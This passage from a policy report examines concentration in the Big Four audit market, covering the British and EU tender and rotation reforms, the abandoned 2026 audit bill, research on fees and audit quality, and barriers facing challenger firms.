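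It could not establish whether the firms were making excessive profits. It also did not find enough evidence that the Big Four were colluding or using unusually low prices to take challengers' clients.

These findings are compatible with GAO's comparison of fees across industries. The Competition Commission asked whether a company could get a better deal by making its auditor compete. If companies in every industry rarely held tenders, they could all be paying too much, and GAO's comparison would not show it.

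### The 2013 remedies and the 2014 Order

The two theories called for different remedies. More competition could even worsen the second problem if firms competed harder to please managers. The Competition Commission therefore combined more frequent tenders with more power for the audit committee.

| Subject | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Tenders | Hold one at least every ten years; after five years without one, say when the next will be and why |
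| Audit inspections | The FRC inspects each FTSE 350 audit about every five years, and the company publishes the grade |
| Reports on firms | The FRC's inspectors report every year on each firm with enough major clients |
| Loan agreements | Lenders may not restrict borrowers to a list or category of auditors |
| Shareholders | They hold an advisory vote on the audit committee's report |
| Audit committee | It alone negotiates fees, starts tenders and recommends an auditor |
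| The FRC's aims | The regulator must take account of competition |

Some of these reforms were only recommendations to the FRC. *The Statutory Audit Services for Large Companies Market Investigation* (2014), issued by the CMA and usually called the Order, made the rules on tenders and audit committees legally binding.

The Order defines a competitive tender as one with bids from two or more auditors, according to the FRC's *Strategic Review of Market Remedies* (2026). A company could therefore comply by inviting only two of the Big Four. BDO, a challenger firm, had welcomed compulsory tenders but warned that they would work only if companies did not confine them to the Big Four.

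### Why five years became ten

In July 2013 the Competition Commission had proposed that companies put their audits out to tender every five years. The partner in charge of an audit already had to step down after five years, so a company could compare firms when it was due to get a new partner anyway. The Commission thought that changing the partner was not enough on its own, because the firm would still want to keep the client. With 350 companies, a five-year limit would produce about 70 tenders a year and a ten-year limit about 35.

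The Big Four objected that frequent tenders would be expensive, lower the quality of audits and make firms compete less hard for each contract. One firm's head of audit said a global company could need up to two years to prepare for a tender, according to JD Supra (2013). The Competition Commission put the cost to the industry at less than £30 million a year, but the Big Four said it would be far higher. KPMG also rejected the finding that the market was uncompetitive.

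These firms had the most to lose from tenders, but others shared their doubts. Nineteen FTSE 350 companies and 12 people who had worked for such companies commented on the proposal, and all but one opposed tenders more often than every ten years. Investors disagreed about the interval. Baillie Gifford supported five years, BlackRock and JP Morgan seven, and most members of the asset managers' trade body ten. Even the challenger firms generally favoured seven to ten years.

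The Competition Commission still thought five years would suit many companies, perhaps most. It accepted a longer limit because of the largest and most complex ones. A bank that changed auditor, for instance, might have to wait while the new firm and its partners moved their accounts and loans elsewhere. If changing was so difficult that the bank was unlikely to do it after five years, rivals would have little reason to bid seriously. The Commission chose ten years for every company, rather than setting a shorter limit for the simpler ones.

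The new limit matched the one the FRC had put in its governance code in 2012, and the FRC (2013) welcomed the change. But the code was "comply or explain", so a company could postpone a tender if it explained why. The Competition Commission removed that option, at an estimated extra cost of only £1.5 million to £3 million. It expected most companies to comply with the code anyway, so the legal limit probably added little to what the FRC had already done.

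### The first rejection of joint audits

The challenger firms wanted a stronger measure that would bring them directly into large audits. In a joint audit, two firms sign the opinion on the whole group of companies and are both responsible for it. In a shared audit, one firm signs the opinion and another audits some of the subsidiaries.

Mazars, a challenger firm, told the Competition Commission that joint auditors would check each other's judgement, and that a joint audit rule had given France the least concentrated audit market in the EU. Deloitte replied that joint and shared audits had missed serious frauds, including those at the bank BCCI and the food company Parmalat. Mazars pointed out that many other scandals had involved a single auditor. These examples don't show which system works better, because they leave out the audits that went well.

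The Competition Commission rejected both kinds of audit. It thought companies would still choose a firm with global reach and experience for most of the work, so challengers would gain little. It could not estimate the cost but expected it to be significant, and investors almost unanimously opposed the idea. Supporters had also argued that a second auditor would provide continuity if the first one failed. The Commission's reasons were about competition and did not mention this benefit, but it might matter most to a regulator deciding whether it could safely close a firm.

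### The European rules of 2016

The EU adopted Regulation 537/2014 in April 2014, and most of it applied from 17 June 2016. The regulation went further than the British Order by making companies change audit firm, a requirement known as mandatory rotation. The basic limit was ten years, but member states could extend it to twenty for companies that held a public tender, or to twenty-four for companies that appointed joint auditors. Britain, then still a member, allowed twenty years if the company held a tender after ten.

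The regulation also barred companies from excluding a firm from a tender because it had only a small share of the market, and audit committees normally had to recommend at least two firms to the board. It voided any contract term that limited a company to certain categories of auditor, such as the Big Four, but no rule required a company to choose a challenger firm.

The incentive for joint audits was also much weaker than the Green Paper's consortium requirement. A company would have to pay two firms and coordinate their work to keep its auditor for four extra years, and it might not need those years for another two decades.

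Rotation could even reduce a company's choice of new auditor. The Investment Association, which represents British investment managers, pointed out that the current auditor might have reached its time limit, while independence rules or work for competitors might exclude other firms. The Competition Commission had declined to further limit the consulting that auditors could sell to their clients, partly because other firms would then sell those clients more consulting and might prefer to keep that work rather than bid for the audit.

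### More tenders, but the same four firms

Companies did begin to change auditor more often. The FRC gives these figures for how long FTSE 350 companies had been with their auditor:

| Time with current auditor | 2012 | 2017 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years or less | 22% | 47% | 35% |
| 6 to 10 years | 28% | 18% | 46% |
| 11 to 15 years | 19% | 11% | 11% |
| 16 to 20 years | 8% | 10% | 6% |
| More than 20 years | 23% | 14% | 1% |

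In 2012, half of these companies had kept their auditor for more than ten years. By 2017, that share had fallen to about a third, and almost half had changed auditor within the previous five years or so.

The new clients went mostly to firms that were already large. *Four-ever*, a 2018 article by the economic consultancy Oxera, counts the FTSE 350 clients of the two leading challenger firms. Grant Thornton had six in both 2013 and 2016, while BDO went from eight to five. In 2018 Grant Thornton announced that it would leave the market for large audits. The Big Four still audited 97 percent of the FTSE 350, about the same as in 2006.

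Oxera had worked for both challengers during the competition inquiry, but the client counts came from a trade magazine's surveys. The counts suggest that the Competition Commission was right that companies would change auditor more often if they had to hold tenders, but too hopeful about new competitors. It had expected predictable tenders to encourage challengers to invest. But companies still preferred firms with FTSE 350 experience, and the rules also required the challengers' own clients to hold tenders, which the Big Four could enter. Challenger firms' share of FTSE 350 audits has since grown, reaching 13 percent in 2024.

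More frequent tenders may still make it a little easier to close a guilty firm. A company that has recently compared bidders knows what they offer, and the losing bidders know something about the company. If its auditor closed suddenly, the company could return to one of them instead of starting a new search. But if all the bidders came from the Big Four, the company would have no more firms to choose from than before the reforms.

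### Break-up and joint audits after Carillion

Carillion, a British construction company audited by KPMG, collapsed in January 2018. Oxera notes that PwC appeared to be the only realistic choice to help manage the insolvency, because each of the other three large firms still had contracts with the company. PwC had also advised Carillion, and later the trustees of its pension scheme. Two parliamentary committees asked for a new competition inquiry to consider breaking up the Big Four.

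The authorities could separate each firm's audit practice from its consulting business. This would leave four audit firms, but more of them could bid because consulting work would no longer disqualify them. The authorities could also split the audit practices themselves into, say, six large firms. Oxera thought a split would increase choice at once, but that giving six firms similar size and international reach would be very difficult. Britain's power to divide a British partnership did not extend to its affiliates in other countries.

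The CMA's *Statutory audit market study*, which ran from October 2018 to April 2019, recommended joint audits for FTSE 350 companies, with one of the two auditors normally required to come from outside the Big Four. The CMA's predecessor had rejected joint audits six years earlier. According to the UK Government's *Government Response*, the CMA also proposed peer reviews, in which another firm checks the auditor's work, for some audits outside the scheme.

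In 2021 the government instead proposed "managed shared audit", in which one of the Big Four would still sign the opinion on the whole group and a challenger firm would audit some of its subsidiaries. This would probably have been cheaper than a joint audit and easier for a smaller firm to manage, but less useful if the main auditor closed. If a challenger did 20 percent of the work on a group's audit, it would know those subsidiaries well, but after a closure it would still have to examine the other 80 percent, and the group accounts as a whole, before it could sign. A joint auditor would already share responsibility for the full opinion.

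Neither version became law. The idea of shared audits had "long since faded from discussion" by early 2026, according to the journalist Gavin Hinks.

### The abandoned audit bill

The government had promised an audit reform bill in 2024. As Hinks describes it, the bill would have replaced the FRC with a stronger regulator, the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority. The new body could have punished directors for serious failures and would have overseen the audit market under a new system. Large private companies would also have become public interest entities.

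On 19 January 2026 the business minister, Blair McDougall, told a parliamentary committee that the government would not go ahead with the reforms. McDougall (2026) gave three reasons. The government wanted to promote growth and reduce burdens on business, and some of the reforms would raise companies' costs. Major reform was less urgent because audits and their regulation had improved since Carillion's collapse. Parliament also had limited time. He still promised to give the FRC a firmer legal basis when time allowed.

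Gill, of the Institute for Government think tank, disputed all three of the government's reasons in *The government is wrong to ditch plans for the Audit and Reporting*. He noted that as recently as September 2025 ministers had said the new regulator would be good for growth, because investors need accounts they can trust. He accepted that the FRC had improved, but said it could not give itself the legal powers it lacked. He also noted that the government had found time to create a football regulator.

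The FRC still gets nearly 40 percent of its income from voluntary contributions by those it regulates, according to Gill. It can take action against company directors only if they are accountants, and it has no power to promote competition among auditors. Jonathan Geldart, head of the Institute of Directors, told Hinks that the government had missed an opportunity by cancelling all the plans instead of refining them. Claire Lindridge of the accountancy body ACCA expected little to change until another crisis.

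Cancelling the bill left the regulator without powers it might have used to encourage a new rival to the Big Four. The cancellation did not itself stop one from emerging, because ministers had already given up on shared audits.

In March 2026 the FRC advised that the 2014 Order was no longer necessary, because other rules covered the same matters and the market had improved. The CMA's *Provisional decision* of August 2026 lists the Order for removal. If it were removed, companies would still have to hold a tender every ten years, because Britain kept the EU regulation after leaving the EU. But the rule that only the audit committee may negotiate terms with the auditor would survive only in an FRC standard that companies have no legal duty to follow. The Competition Commission introduced that rule to stop auditors from competing to please managers.

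## Evidence on audit fees and audit quality

British and European reformers wanted more competitors partly because they thought having only four large firms made audits more expensive or less careful. Accounting researchers have tested both ideas, mostly with American data. Several found that companies pay more when fewer firms can do their audits. The results on quality conflict, but most researchers have not found that audits get worse as the Big Four's market share grows.

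### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Comparing audits before and after Arthur Andersen closed mixes the effect of losing a large firm with the effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law in July 2002, a month before Andersen stopped auditing public companies. The Act added work to audits and gave managers and auditors stronger reasons to be careful, so it could have raised both fees and quality even if the number of large firms had not changed.

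Many researchers instead compare cities or industries in the same year, because the Big Four's shares vary among them. But concentrated markets differ from competitive ones in other ways. A small city may have few audit offices but also low salaries, so fees there could be low even if competition is weak. In some industries, as GAO suggested, clients may be paying a leading firm for its expertise.

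Large audit firms also attract different clients. A well-run company with good accounting systems makes few errors whoever audits it. If such companies tend to hire the Big Four, the Big Four will appear to do better audits than they really do.

Quality is harder to measure than fees, because outsiders cannot watch an audit. Researchers mostly use two substitutes:

- A restatement is a company's correction of financial statements it has already published.
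- Discretionary accruals, also called abnormal accruals, are the part of reported profit that comes from accounting estimates rather than cash and that the company's circumstances do not explain.

A company that expects customers to leave $5 million of bills unpaid can add $2 million to its profit by cutting the estimate to $3 million. Researchers predict a company's normal accruals from figures such as its sales growth, equipment and profitability, and treat the difference between actual and predicted accruals as discretionary. A large difference suggests, but does not prove, that the auditor let managers inflate profit.

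Both measures depend on the client as well as the auditor, a problem that *On Controlling for Misstatement Risk* discusses for restatements. Researchers often confuse audit quality with the quality of the client's own reporting, according to a survey by Lennox, Li and Wang summarised in KU Business' *Accounting research insights*. Restatements also capture only the errors that someone finds, so if nobody discovers what a lenient auditor missed, the audit looks as good as a strict one.

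### Studies of fees

Accountancy Age's *Big four control directly linked to higher audit fees* reports London School of Economics research on how Andersen's closure affected fees in Britain. The researchers estimated that the change from five large firms to four raised listed companies' average audit fee by 2.4 percent, after excluding other factors such as new regulation. They also calculated that British companies' audit fees could fall by 7 percent if the Big Four's market share fell by ten percentage points.

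BDO Stoy Hayward, then the British member of the BDO network, commissioned the research. The firm competed with the Big Four and stood to gain from reforms that helped smaller firms. Its managing partner, Jeremy Newman, said the findings showed that the market's structure had to change. The 2.4 percent estimate is nevertheless modest, though higher than the less than 1 percent that GAO's fee model gave for large American companies. The 7 percent figure deserves more caution because it describes a market change that had not happened.

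Earlier American researchers had found either no link between concentration and audit fees or lower fees in concentrated markets, according to Spears School of Business' *The changing U.S. audit market structure and pricing* (2016). Eshleman and Lawson re-examined the question in *Audit Market Structure and Audit Pricing* (2017) and found that fees were higher where the market was more concentrated.

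Chu, Simunic and colleagues (2014) estimated how many firms in the local market could audit each company efficiently, rather than relying on a concentration index. They found that fees rose steadily as that number fell. Their model assumes that changing auditors costs the client money. If a rival would charge $1 million and the change would cost another $100,000, the current auditor can charge up to $1.1 million before the client gains by leaving. Counting the firms that could do each audit is closer to the problem of replacing a closed firm than comparing market shares is, but the study still measures the price of an audit, not whether one is available.

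Higher fees may also pay for more work. Moon (2018), in *Do Clients Get What They Pay For?*, describes conflicting results from companies that paid more than their size and business would predict. Lobo and Zhao found that these companies had fewer restatements, which is consistent with a more thorough audit. Hribar and colleagues found that they had more restatements, perhaps because auditors charge extra when a client's accounts look risky. A rise in fees therefore doesn't by itself show that clients are worse off.

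### Quality in American cities

Boone, Khurana and Raman (2012), in *Audit Market Concentration and Auditor Tolerance for Earnings Management*, looked for auditor leniency where managers have a strong motive to adjust the accounts. They studied companies whose profits between 2003 and 2009 would have fallen short of analysts' forecasts without discretionary accruals. For example, if analysts expected $1.00 a share from a company that would otherwise report $0.98, managers could meet the forecast with two cents of favourable estimates.

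Such companies were more likely to reach their targets in metropolitan areas with more concentrated audit markets. Across a wider group, higher concentration also made companies more likely to just beat their forecasts rather than just miss them. Boone and colleagues said these results were consistent with policymakers' fear that the Big Four's dominance makes auditors complacent.

*Audit Market Concentration and Audit Quality* (Kallapur, Sankaraguruswamy and Zang, 2010) reached the opposite conclusion. It found smaller discretionary accruals in more concentrated cities, which suggests that managers there manipulated profits less. Because the study controlled for each year's conditions, improvements that Sarbanes-Oxley brought to every city are unlikely to explain the result. But, as in GAO's fee model, this control also prevents the study from detecting any harm that Andersen's closure did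 everywhere at once.

Newton, Wang and Wilkins (2013) measured audit quality by restatements and also found no harm from concentration. Companies restated their accounts more often in American cities where audit firms faced more competition, possibly because a company with many auditors to choose from can more easily replace a strict one.

These findings need not contradict each other. An auditor might refuse a client's large adjustments but allow a small one that adds the two cents per share the client needs to meet an earnings forecast. Such small adjustments would hardly change the average size of accruals and might never lead to a restatement.

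Nam Ho (2019), in *Competition in the Market for Assurance Services*, found that audit quality was highest at an intermediate level of competition. If so, more competition would improve audits in a city with very little of it but make them worse in a city that already had a lot.

### Big Four dominance in 42 countries

Concentration can mean that the Big Four have most of the market, or that one or two of them have most of the Big Four's work. Francis, Michas and Seavey (2013), in *Does Audit Market Concentration Harm the Quality of Audited Earnings?*, measured these two kinds separately. Their data covered 42 countries from 1999 to 2007, with 55,408 annual observations of companies that had Big Four auditors. The sample included Andersen and its clients until 2001.

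They measured the Big Four's combined share as the percentage of companies in each country and industry that used one of the four. It averaged 59 percent and ranged from 17 percent in China to 93 percent in Hungary. To measure inequality among the four, they calculated the HHI from the sales of Big Four clients alone, on a scale with a maximum of 1 rather than 10,000. Four equal shares give an index of 0.25, while shares of 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent give 0.42. The country averages ranged from 0.38 in the United States to 0.98 in Poland, where a single firm did almost all of the Big Four's audit work in a typical industry.

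Where the Big Four had a larger combined share, their clients had smaller accruals, reported losses more often and recognised losses sooner. The researchers took these as signs of better audits, since managers usually want to avoid or delay reporting a loss. But where one or two of the Big Four dominated the others, all three measures were worse.

Francis and colleagues suggest that a small member of the Big Four may not have enough staff to bid for a dominant firm's large clients. National licensing rules also make it hard to bring in senior people from the firm's practices abroad. A company might therefore get only one or two serious bidders even if all four firms operate in its country.

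The researchers controlled for lasting differences between countries, such as the strength of their legal systems. The results also held when they left out the United States, and when they left out 2002, the year Andersen's clients moved to new auditors. But the researchers could not rule out every change within a country that might have affected both its audit market and its companies' accounts.

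### Persistent profits without worse audits

*Profit Persistence in the U.S. Audit Market* (Ciconte and Kitto, 2025) measured competition by the profits on individual audits. Firms do not publish this data, but the PCAOB collects it from them. According to Going Concern's *Fewer Auditors in the Game, Perfectly Fine Audits?*, the researchers used the PCAOB data to build a record of Big Four audits from 2008 to 2016 of companies that file with the SEC.

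The researchers measured profit using the realisation rate, which is the share of its standard hourly charges that a firm collects. If a team works 10,000 hours at a standard rate of $300, the full charge is $3 million, and a fee of $2.1 million gives a realisation rate of 70 percent. They defined an audit's abnormal profitability as how much its profitability differed from that of all the audits in the same year.

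In a competitive market, high profits should not last, because rivals will offer the client a lower fee. To test this, the researchers compared each year's abnormal profit with the previous year's. In simplified form:

*π*ₜ = *a* + *λπ*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ

Here *π* is abnormal profit, *t* is the year, *a* is a constant, *e* is the unexplained remainder, and *λ* measures persistence. If *a* and *e* are ignored and *λ* is 0.2, an audit that starts out ten percentage points more profitable than average has an advantage of two points after one year and 0.4 points after two. If *λ* is 0.8, the advantage is still 6.4 points after two years, which suggests that rivals are putting little pressure on the fee.

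Ciconte and Kitto found that abnormal profits persisted on individual audits and at particular offices. In the abstract of an earlier version, Kitto and Ciconte called concentration a key determinant of this persistence. They also reported that offices with more persistent profits were less likely to lose clients. These findings support critics who say the audit market lacks competition.

The researchers then tested whether persistence was related to auditors' hours and to three measures of quality: restatements, discretionary accruals and the PCAOB's inspection findings. Where profits were more persistent, auditors worked fewer hours but quality was higher. "We don't find any evidence that a lack of competition is problematic," Ciconte said. He thought some offices had developed skills and methods that rivals could not easily copy, and that clients stayed because changing auditor would be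 costly.

Given the quality results, greater efficiency is a more likely explanation for the fewer hours than auditors cutting corners. Inspection findings are useful evidence of quality because they do not depend on a client admitting an error. Constance, Lennox and Li, in research also summarised by KU Business, found that firms with more inspection deficiencies were more likely to have clients with misstated accounts later.

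Ciconte's explanation raises a problem for the measure, however. If offices earn lasting profits because they are more skilled, persistence may be measuring skill rather than weak competition. The study would then show that good auditors are profitable, not that a lack of rivals does no harm. Easy clients could produce the same pattern, since their audits take fewer hours and turn up fewer errors. Ciconte and Kitto say they are cautious about inferring cause.

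The profit measure also compares Big Four audits only with each other. If all four firms overcharged every client by 10 percent, no audit would look abnormal. Chen, Elemes and colleagues (2022) examined the accounts of Britain's largest audit firms and found that the Big Four had higher profit margins than smaller firms, especially on large and complex clients. In 2013 the Competition Commission could not establish whether the firms' profits were excessive. Higher margins alone do not show that they were, because they too could come from skill.

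Ciconte and Kitto's study was part of Kitto's PCAOB fellowship, according to Kitto's CV (2026). The PCAOB approves fellows' research topics but does not evaluate their conclusions. The findings also do not simply favour the PCAOB, which had expressed concern about weak competition.

### How matching weakens the Big Four advantage

Auditors and clients choose each other. A company with sound accounts may want a well-known auditor, and a large firm may turn away a company whose accounts look risky. In the hypothetical example below, sound companies restate their accounts 1 percent of the time and risky companies 5 percent of the time, whoever audits them.

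| | Big Four | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Sound clients | 1,500 | 500 |
| Risky clients | 500 | 1,500 |
| Restatements | 15 + 25 = 40 | 5 + 75 = 80 |
| Restatement rate | 2% | 4% |

The Big Four's clients restate their accounts half as often as other auditors' clients, entirely because more of them are sound. Researchers can adjust for differences they can see, such as company size, but not directly for others, such as managers' honesty.

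In *Two-Sided Matching in the Audit Market*, Li, McNichols and Raghunandan (2025) built a statistical model of how auditors and clients choose each other, including choices based on qualities that researchers cannot observe. They looked at serious restatements and serious exchanges of letters in which SEC staff question a company's filings. Once they accounted for this matching, the apparent benefit of a Big Four auditor weakened or disappeared.

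An earlier study by the same researchers, *A two-sided matching model of the audit market for IPO firms* (2018), gave a different result for companies selling shares to the public for the first time. Big Four clients were still significantly less likely to restate their accounts after a similar adjustment. The Big Four may therefore improve the accounts of some kinds of company but not others.

Boone and colleagues also compared the Big Four with mid-tier firms in *Is Audit Quality Different for Big 4 and Mid-Tier Auditors?* (2009). Using data from 2003 to 2006, they concluded that a Big Four client could use a mid-tier firm without harming audit quality, where such a firm was a realistic option. Big Four clients appeared to raise money from shareholders more cheaply. They thought this was probably because investors could hope to recover more from a large firm in a lawsuit, rather than because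 its audits were better.

If much of the Big Four's advantage in audit quality reflects the kind of clients they have, moving a company to a challenger firm after its Big Four auditor closes might reduce audit quality less than simple comparisons suggest. This is least certain for the largest companies, because almost all of them use the Big Four and researchers have few comparable audits by other firms.

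### Average effects and the loss of another firm

Studies of fees and profits mostly agree that competition among the Big Four is imperfect. Kallapur and colleagues, Newton and colleagues, Francis and colleagues, and Ciconte and Kitto found no general decline in audit quality where the four firms were stronger or faced less competition. The main exceptions are Boone and colleagues' results on profit forecasts and the harm that Francis and colleagues found when one or two firms dominated the rest.

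None of this directly tests Cunningham's argument that auditors become careless if they believe the government will not let their firm close. Comparing cities would not reveal this effect, because such a belief could affect every Big Four office in the country, in competitive and concentrated cities alike.

National trends are more relevant to his argument. *The State of Audit Quality*, by Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, found that the rate of serious restatements by American public companies had been low since 2007, compared with the 5 percent risk of error that accountants often treat as acceptable, and had fallen over time. An Ernst and Young professorship helped to fund one of the researchers. The results are some evidence against widespread carelessness, but Sarbanes-Oxley and regular inspections may have improved audits enough to hide the effect of moral hazard. However, the PCAOB's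 chair called the 46 percent deficiency rate among inspected audits "unacceptably high", although an audit can be deficient even when the client's accounts are correct.

The studies also cannot show what would happen with three large firms, because four remained after Andersen closed and the later data come from that market. Francis and colleagues expressly excluded the collapse of another firm from their study. Losing another firm could have a much larger effect than losing Andersen did, especially on companies that already have few auditors to choose from because of independence rules.

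Averages can leave out the companies that matter most to a prosecutor or regulator deciding whether to close an audit firm. Suppose a firm with 1,000 clients closes, and 980 of them find a new auditor and pay 2 percent more, while 20 find no auditor. A study of fees would report a 2 percent increase, because the other 20 companies would have no audit fees to include. A study of restatements would also miss them, because they would have no audited accounts to correct.

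## Whether smaller firms could take over the largest audits

If a Big Four firm closed and independence rules barred the other three from auditing some of its clients, those clients would have to hire a smaller firm. In GAO's 2003 survey, 88 percent of large companies said they would not consider one. Oxera's *Competition and choice in the UK audit market* (2006), a study for the British government and the FRC, found that fewer than 10 percent of the FTSE 350 companies it surveyed would consider one.

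A shortage of trained auditors is harder to overcome than doubts about quality. A company with no other choice might set aside its doubts about a smaller firm, but a firm without enough auditors could not do the work. In GAO's later survey, about 90 percent of large companies gave lack of capacity as one reason they would not use a smaller firm. That was their opinion, however, and many of the audit committee chairs Oxera surveyed admitted that they did not know the mid-tier firms well.

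### Staff numbers

British companies publish what they pay for an audit but not how many hours it takes, so fees are the best available guide to the size of the job. According to the FRC's *Audit market and competition developments* (2025), FTSE 350 companies paid £1.37 billion in audit fees in 2024, and the ten largest fees made up 31 percent of the total. The FRC's percentages imply these approximate amounts:

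| Audit fees, 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Average of the ten largest FTSE 350 fees | £42 million |
| All challenger firms' fees from the FTSE 350 | £27 million |
| BDO's fees from all public interest entities | £59 million |
| Forvis Mazars' fees from all public interest entities | £29 million |

A global bank audit with a £42 million fee would increase the public interest work of BDO, the largest challenger firm in Britain, by about 70 percent. It would more than double that of Forvis Mazars, the successor to Mazars. Part of the fee would pay for work abroad, but the challenger would need staff there too.

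At a hypothetical average rate of £150 an hour, £42 million would pay for 280,000 hours, or a year's work for 175 people who each spend 1,600 hours on audits. If 40 percent of those hours fell between January and March, the bank's audit would need about 215 people working 40 hours a week during those months. BDO has about 14 audit staff for each partner or other person who can sign an audit opinion, so the job would also occupy about 14 of those signatories.

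Few audit firms have spare staff. The FRC's *Firm Metrics* (2026) covers 12 firms, and audit managers at all of them worked more than their contracted hours. Managers worked 107 percent of those hours at BDO and between 110 and 115 percent at the Big Four, so if one of the Big Four failed, the others would also struggle to absorb new clients. Software may eventually reduce the hours an audit takes, but the FRC's inspectors saw little use of generative AI in the audits they examined in 2025/26.

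Staff numbers therefore limit smaller firms, which told GAO that finding staff was their most common obstacle to growth. Hiring would be easier if one of the Big Four closed, because its auditors would need jobs. A smaller firm could hire the team that already audited the bank, much as the Big Four hired Andersen's staff. It would have to outbid the three remaining large firms and pay the team's salaries before receiving the bank's fee.

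### Industry expertise and global reach

Lack of expertise is also a limit, even for large firms. Oxera found that in 2006 only three audit firms had a significant share of the audits of the FTSE 350's banks or of its insurers, so even one of the Big Four had little of this work.

A challenger can build expertise on smaller clients. Greg Simpson, head of audit at Forvis Mazars in Britain, told the journalist Crump that fewer than a quarter of the roughly 150 banks incorporated in the country are listed. He found unlisted companies less resistant to challengers. PKF Littlejohn, another challenger, has specialised in insurers, natural resources and technology.

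But auditing a small British lender does not prepare a firm for a bank that trades derivatives in dozens of countries. Some challengers still struggle with basic parts of financial audits. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports weaknesses in the audit of provisions, including expected credit losses, among a group of six challengers that includes Grant Thornton and RSM. Expected credit losses are a bank's estimate of how much its borrowers won't repay, and a small change in that estimate can wipe out a year's profit. At Forvis Mazars, inspectors found problems with technical provisions, the money an insurer sets aside for claims.

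A multinational also needs auditors in each country who use the same methods and finish on time. Oxera ranked the lack of an integrated international network as the second most important barrier, and thought it would take a long time to overcome because the firms in a network have to coordinate their investment. For instance, a network's Brazilian firm has little reason to train a team for large banks until the network wins one as a client, but a large bank has little reason to hire the network without that team. This barrier limits smaller firms' capacity to audit a global bank, but hardly matters for a retailer with shops only in Britain.

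### Reputation with boards and lenders

Oxera ranked reputation as the most important barrier. It found that companies wanted an audit, useful advice alongside it, and a kind of insurance against catastrophe and damage to their reputation. It compared this insurance to the "IBM effect", from the saying that nobody was ever fired for buying IBM. If the accounts later turn out to be wrong, shareholders will find it harder to blame a board that hired one of the Big Four. Directors may therefore avoid a challenger even if they think its audits are just as good.

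Smaller firms also struggle to improve their reputations because they lack the long record of FTSE 350 work that the Competition Commission found companies wanted. Lenders can no longer insist on a Big Four auditor, but they can still prefer a firm they know.

Doubts about quality are not entirely prejudice, however. The FRC's inspectors grade a sample of each large firm's audits every year. These are the percentages that they rated good or in need of only limited improvement, from the FRC's metrics:

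| Firm | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | 89% | 90% | 95% |
| Deloitte | 94% | 95% | 90% |
| EY | 76% | 90% | 90% |
| PwC | 76% | 90% | 89% |
| Forvis Mazars | 44% | 90% | 70% |
| BDO | 39% | 50% | 50% |

The samples are small, so one or two bad audits can change a firm's result considerably, as the swings at Forvis Mazars suggest. But BDO has been well behind the Big Four in all three years, and only half of the audits inspected at firms outside these six reached the same standard in 2025/26.

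These inspections are better evidence about the firms themselves than the American study by Boone and colleagues, which found no such gap but relied on clients' financial accounts. Even so, a company that has lost its auditor and has no eligible Big Four replacement would have to choose between a possibly weaker audit and no audit.

### Capital, liability and the cost of bidding

Oxera modelled two ways for a mid-tier firm to enter the market for large audits: bidding for the biggest clients immediately, or working up to them in steps. Neither looked like a good investment, because the firm would have to spend heavily at the start and wait a long time to recover the money.

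If a challenger spent £20 million on recruits and systems and then made £500,000 a year in profit from each FTSE 100 client, it would need eight of these clients for five years to break even. At the time of Oxera's study, only about two FTSE 100 companies changed auditor in a typical year, so a challenger that won every one of them would have needed four years to gain eight clients. Compulsory tenders have since made opportunities to compete for these audits more frequent.

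The need for capital limits smaller firms' expansion, and the partnership structure makes this worse. A partner close to retirement would give up income now for profits that would go to younger colleagues. Oxera thought this could make expansion unattractive to some partners even when it suited others. An outside investor can ease this problem by paying for the expansion.

The effect of liability is harder to measure, and Oxera did not study it in detail. Larger clients can bring larger lawsuits, such as the $1 billion claim that PwC faced over a failed American bank. If an audit carried a 1 percent chance each year of a £1 billion claim, the expected cost would be £10 million a year, almost a quarter of a £42 million fee. An insurer would charge more than that to cover the whole risk, if it would cover it at all. A Big Four firm can spread this risk over many more partners and clients than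 a challenger can. Liability therefore limits what a challenger can safely accept, even if its audits are good.

A fine that one of the Big Four could easily pay may also persuade a smaller firm to stop auditing large companies. Grant Thornton withdrew from large British audits after a series of fines and is now trying to return, according to The Irish Times' *Grant Thornton seeks tougher UK regulation* (2026). Such a withdrawal would leave the authorities with one fewer substitute when they consider closing a larger firm.

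How much a challenger firm spends on bids for each client it wins depends heavily on how seriously boards take those bids. Suppose a bid costs £300,000. A firm that wins one tender in three spends £900,000 for each new client, while a firm that wins one in ten spends £3 million. If each audit earned £500,000 of profit a year, the second firm would need six years to recover its bidding costs. Challengers have reason to expect to win few tenders. The FRC counted 29 FTSE 350 companies that changed auditor in 2024, and all of them moved from one Big Four firm to another.

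### Challengers' gains since 2020

Challenger firms audit far more British public interest entities than they did in 2020, but their share of the fees from large listed companies has barely changed. The FRC gives these shares for all firms outside the Big Four:

| Year | Public interest entity audits | FTSE 350 audits | FTSE 350 audit fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 22% | 6% | 1% |
| 2021 | 27% | 8% | 1% |
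| 2022 | 35% | 11% | 2% |
| 2023 | 39% | 13% | 2% |
| 2024 | 40% | 13% | 2% |

The challengers' FTSE 350 clients paid an average of about £600,000 in 2024, compared with about £4.4 million for the Big Four's clients. Across all public interest entities, challengers did 40 percent of the audits and earned 9 percent of the fees. Much of their growth came from unlisted banks and insurers, and from small companies that exist only to issue debt, according to Crump. Forty firms audited public interest entities in 2024, but only 16 audited more than ten.

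The Big Four gave up many of their smaller clients by choice. *Big Four's AIM exodus accelerates as mid-tier firms seize mandates* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) describes their deliberate retreat from AIM, London's market for smaller companies. *Big Four Firms Halve UK Clients Across 20 Years* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that they lost more than half of their UK-listed clients over that period, while the combined market value of the companies they audited more than doubled. BDO now has the second-largest number of listed clients, but it earns only 4 percent of the fees from public interest entities, so its client count alone doesn't show that it could replace one of the Big Four.

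Challengers have gained more ground among medium-sized companies. In 2021 they audited 7.6 percent of the FTSE 250 and none of the FTSE 100, according to IR Impact's *Big four accounting firms maintain hold on FTSE 100, finds FRC data* (2021). Umesh (2026) reports that by 2025 the five largest challengers alone audited nearly 18 percent of the FTSE 250, or about 45 companies, up from about 13 percent a year earlier. The figures come from the audit firms, and the FRC does not check them, according to its *Key Facts and Trends in the Accountancy Profession 2026*. However, an outside count in Bloomberg Law's *Outside Cash Helps UK Mid-Sized Firms Grab Listed Company Audits* (2025) was similar, with the Big Four auditing 83 percent of the FTSE 250. The Big Four still audited 97 of the 100 largest listed companies.

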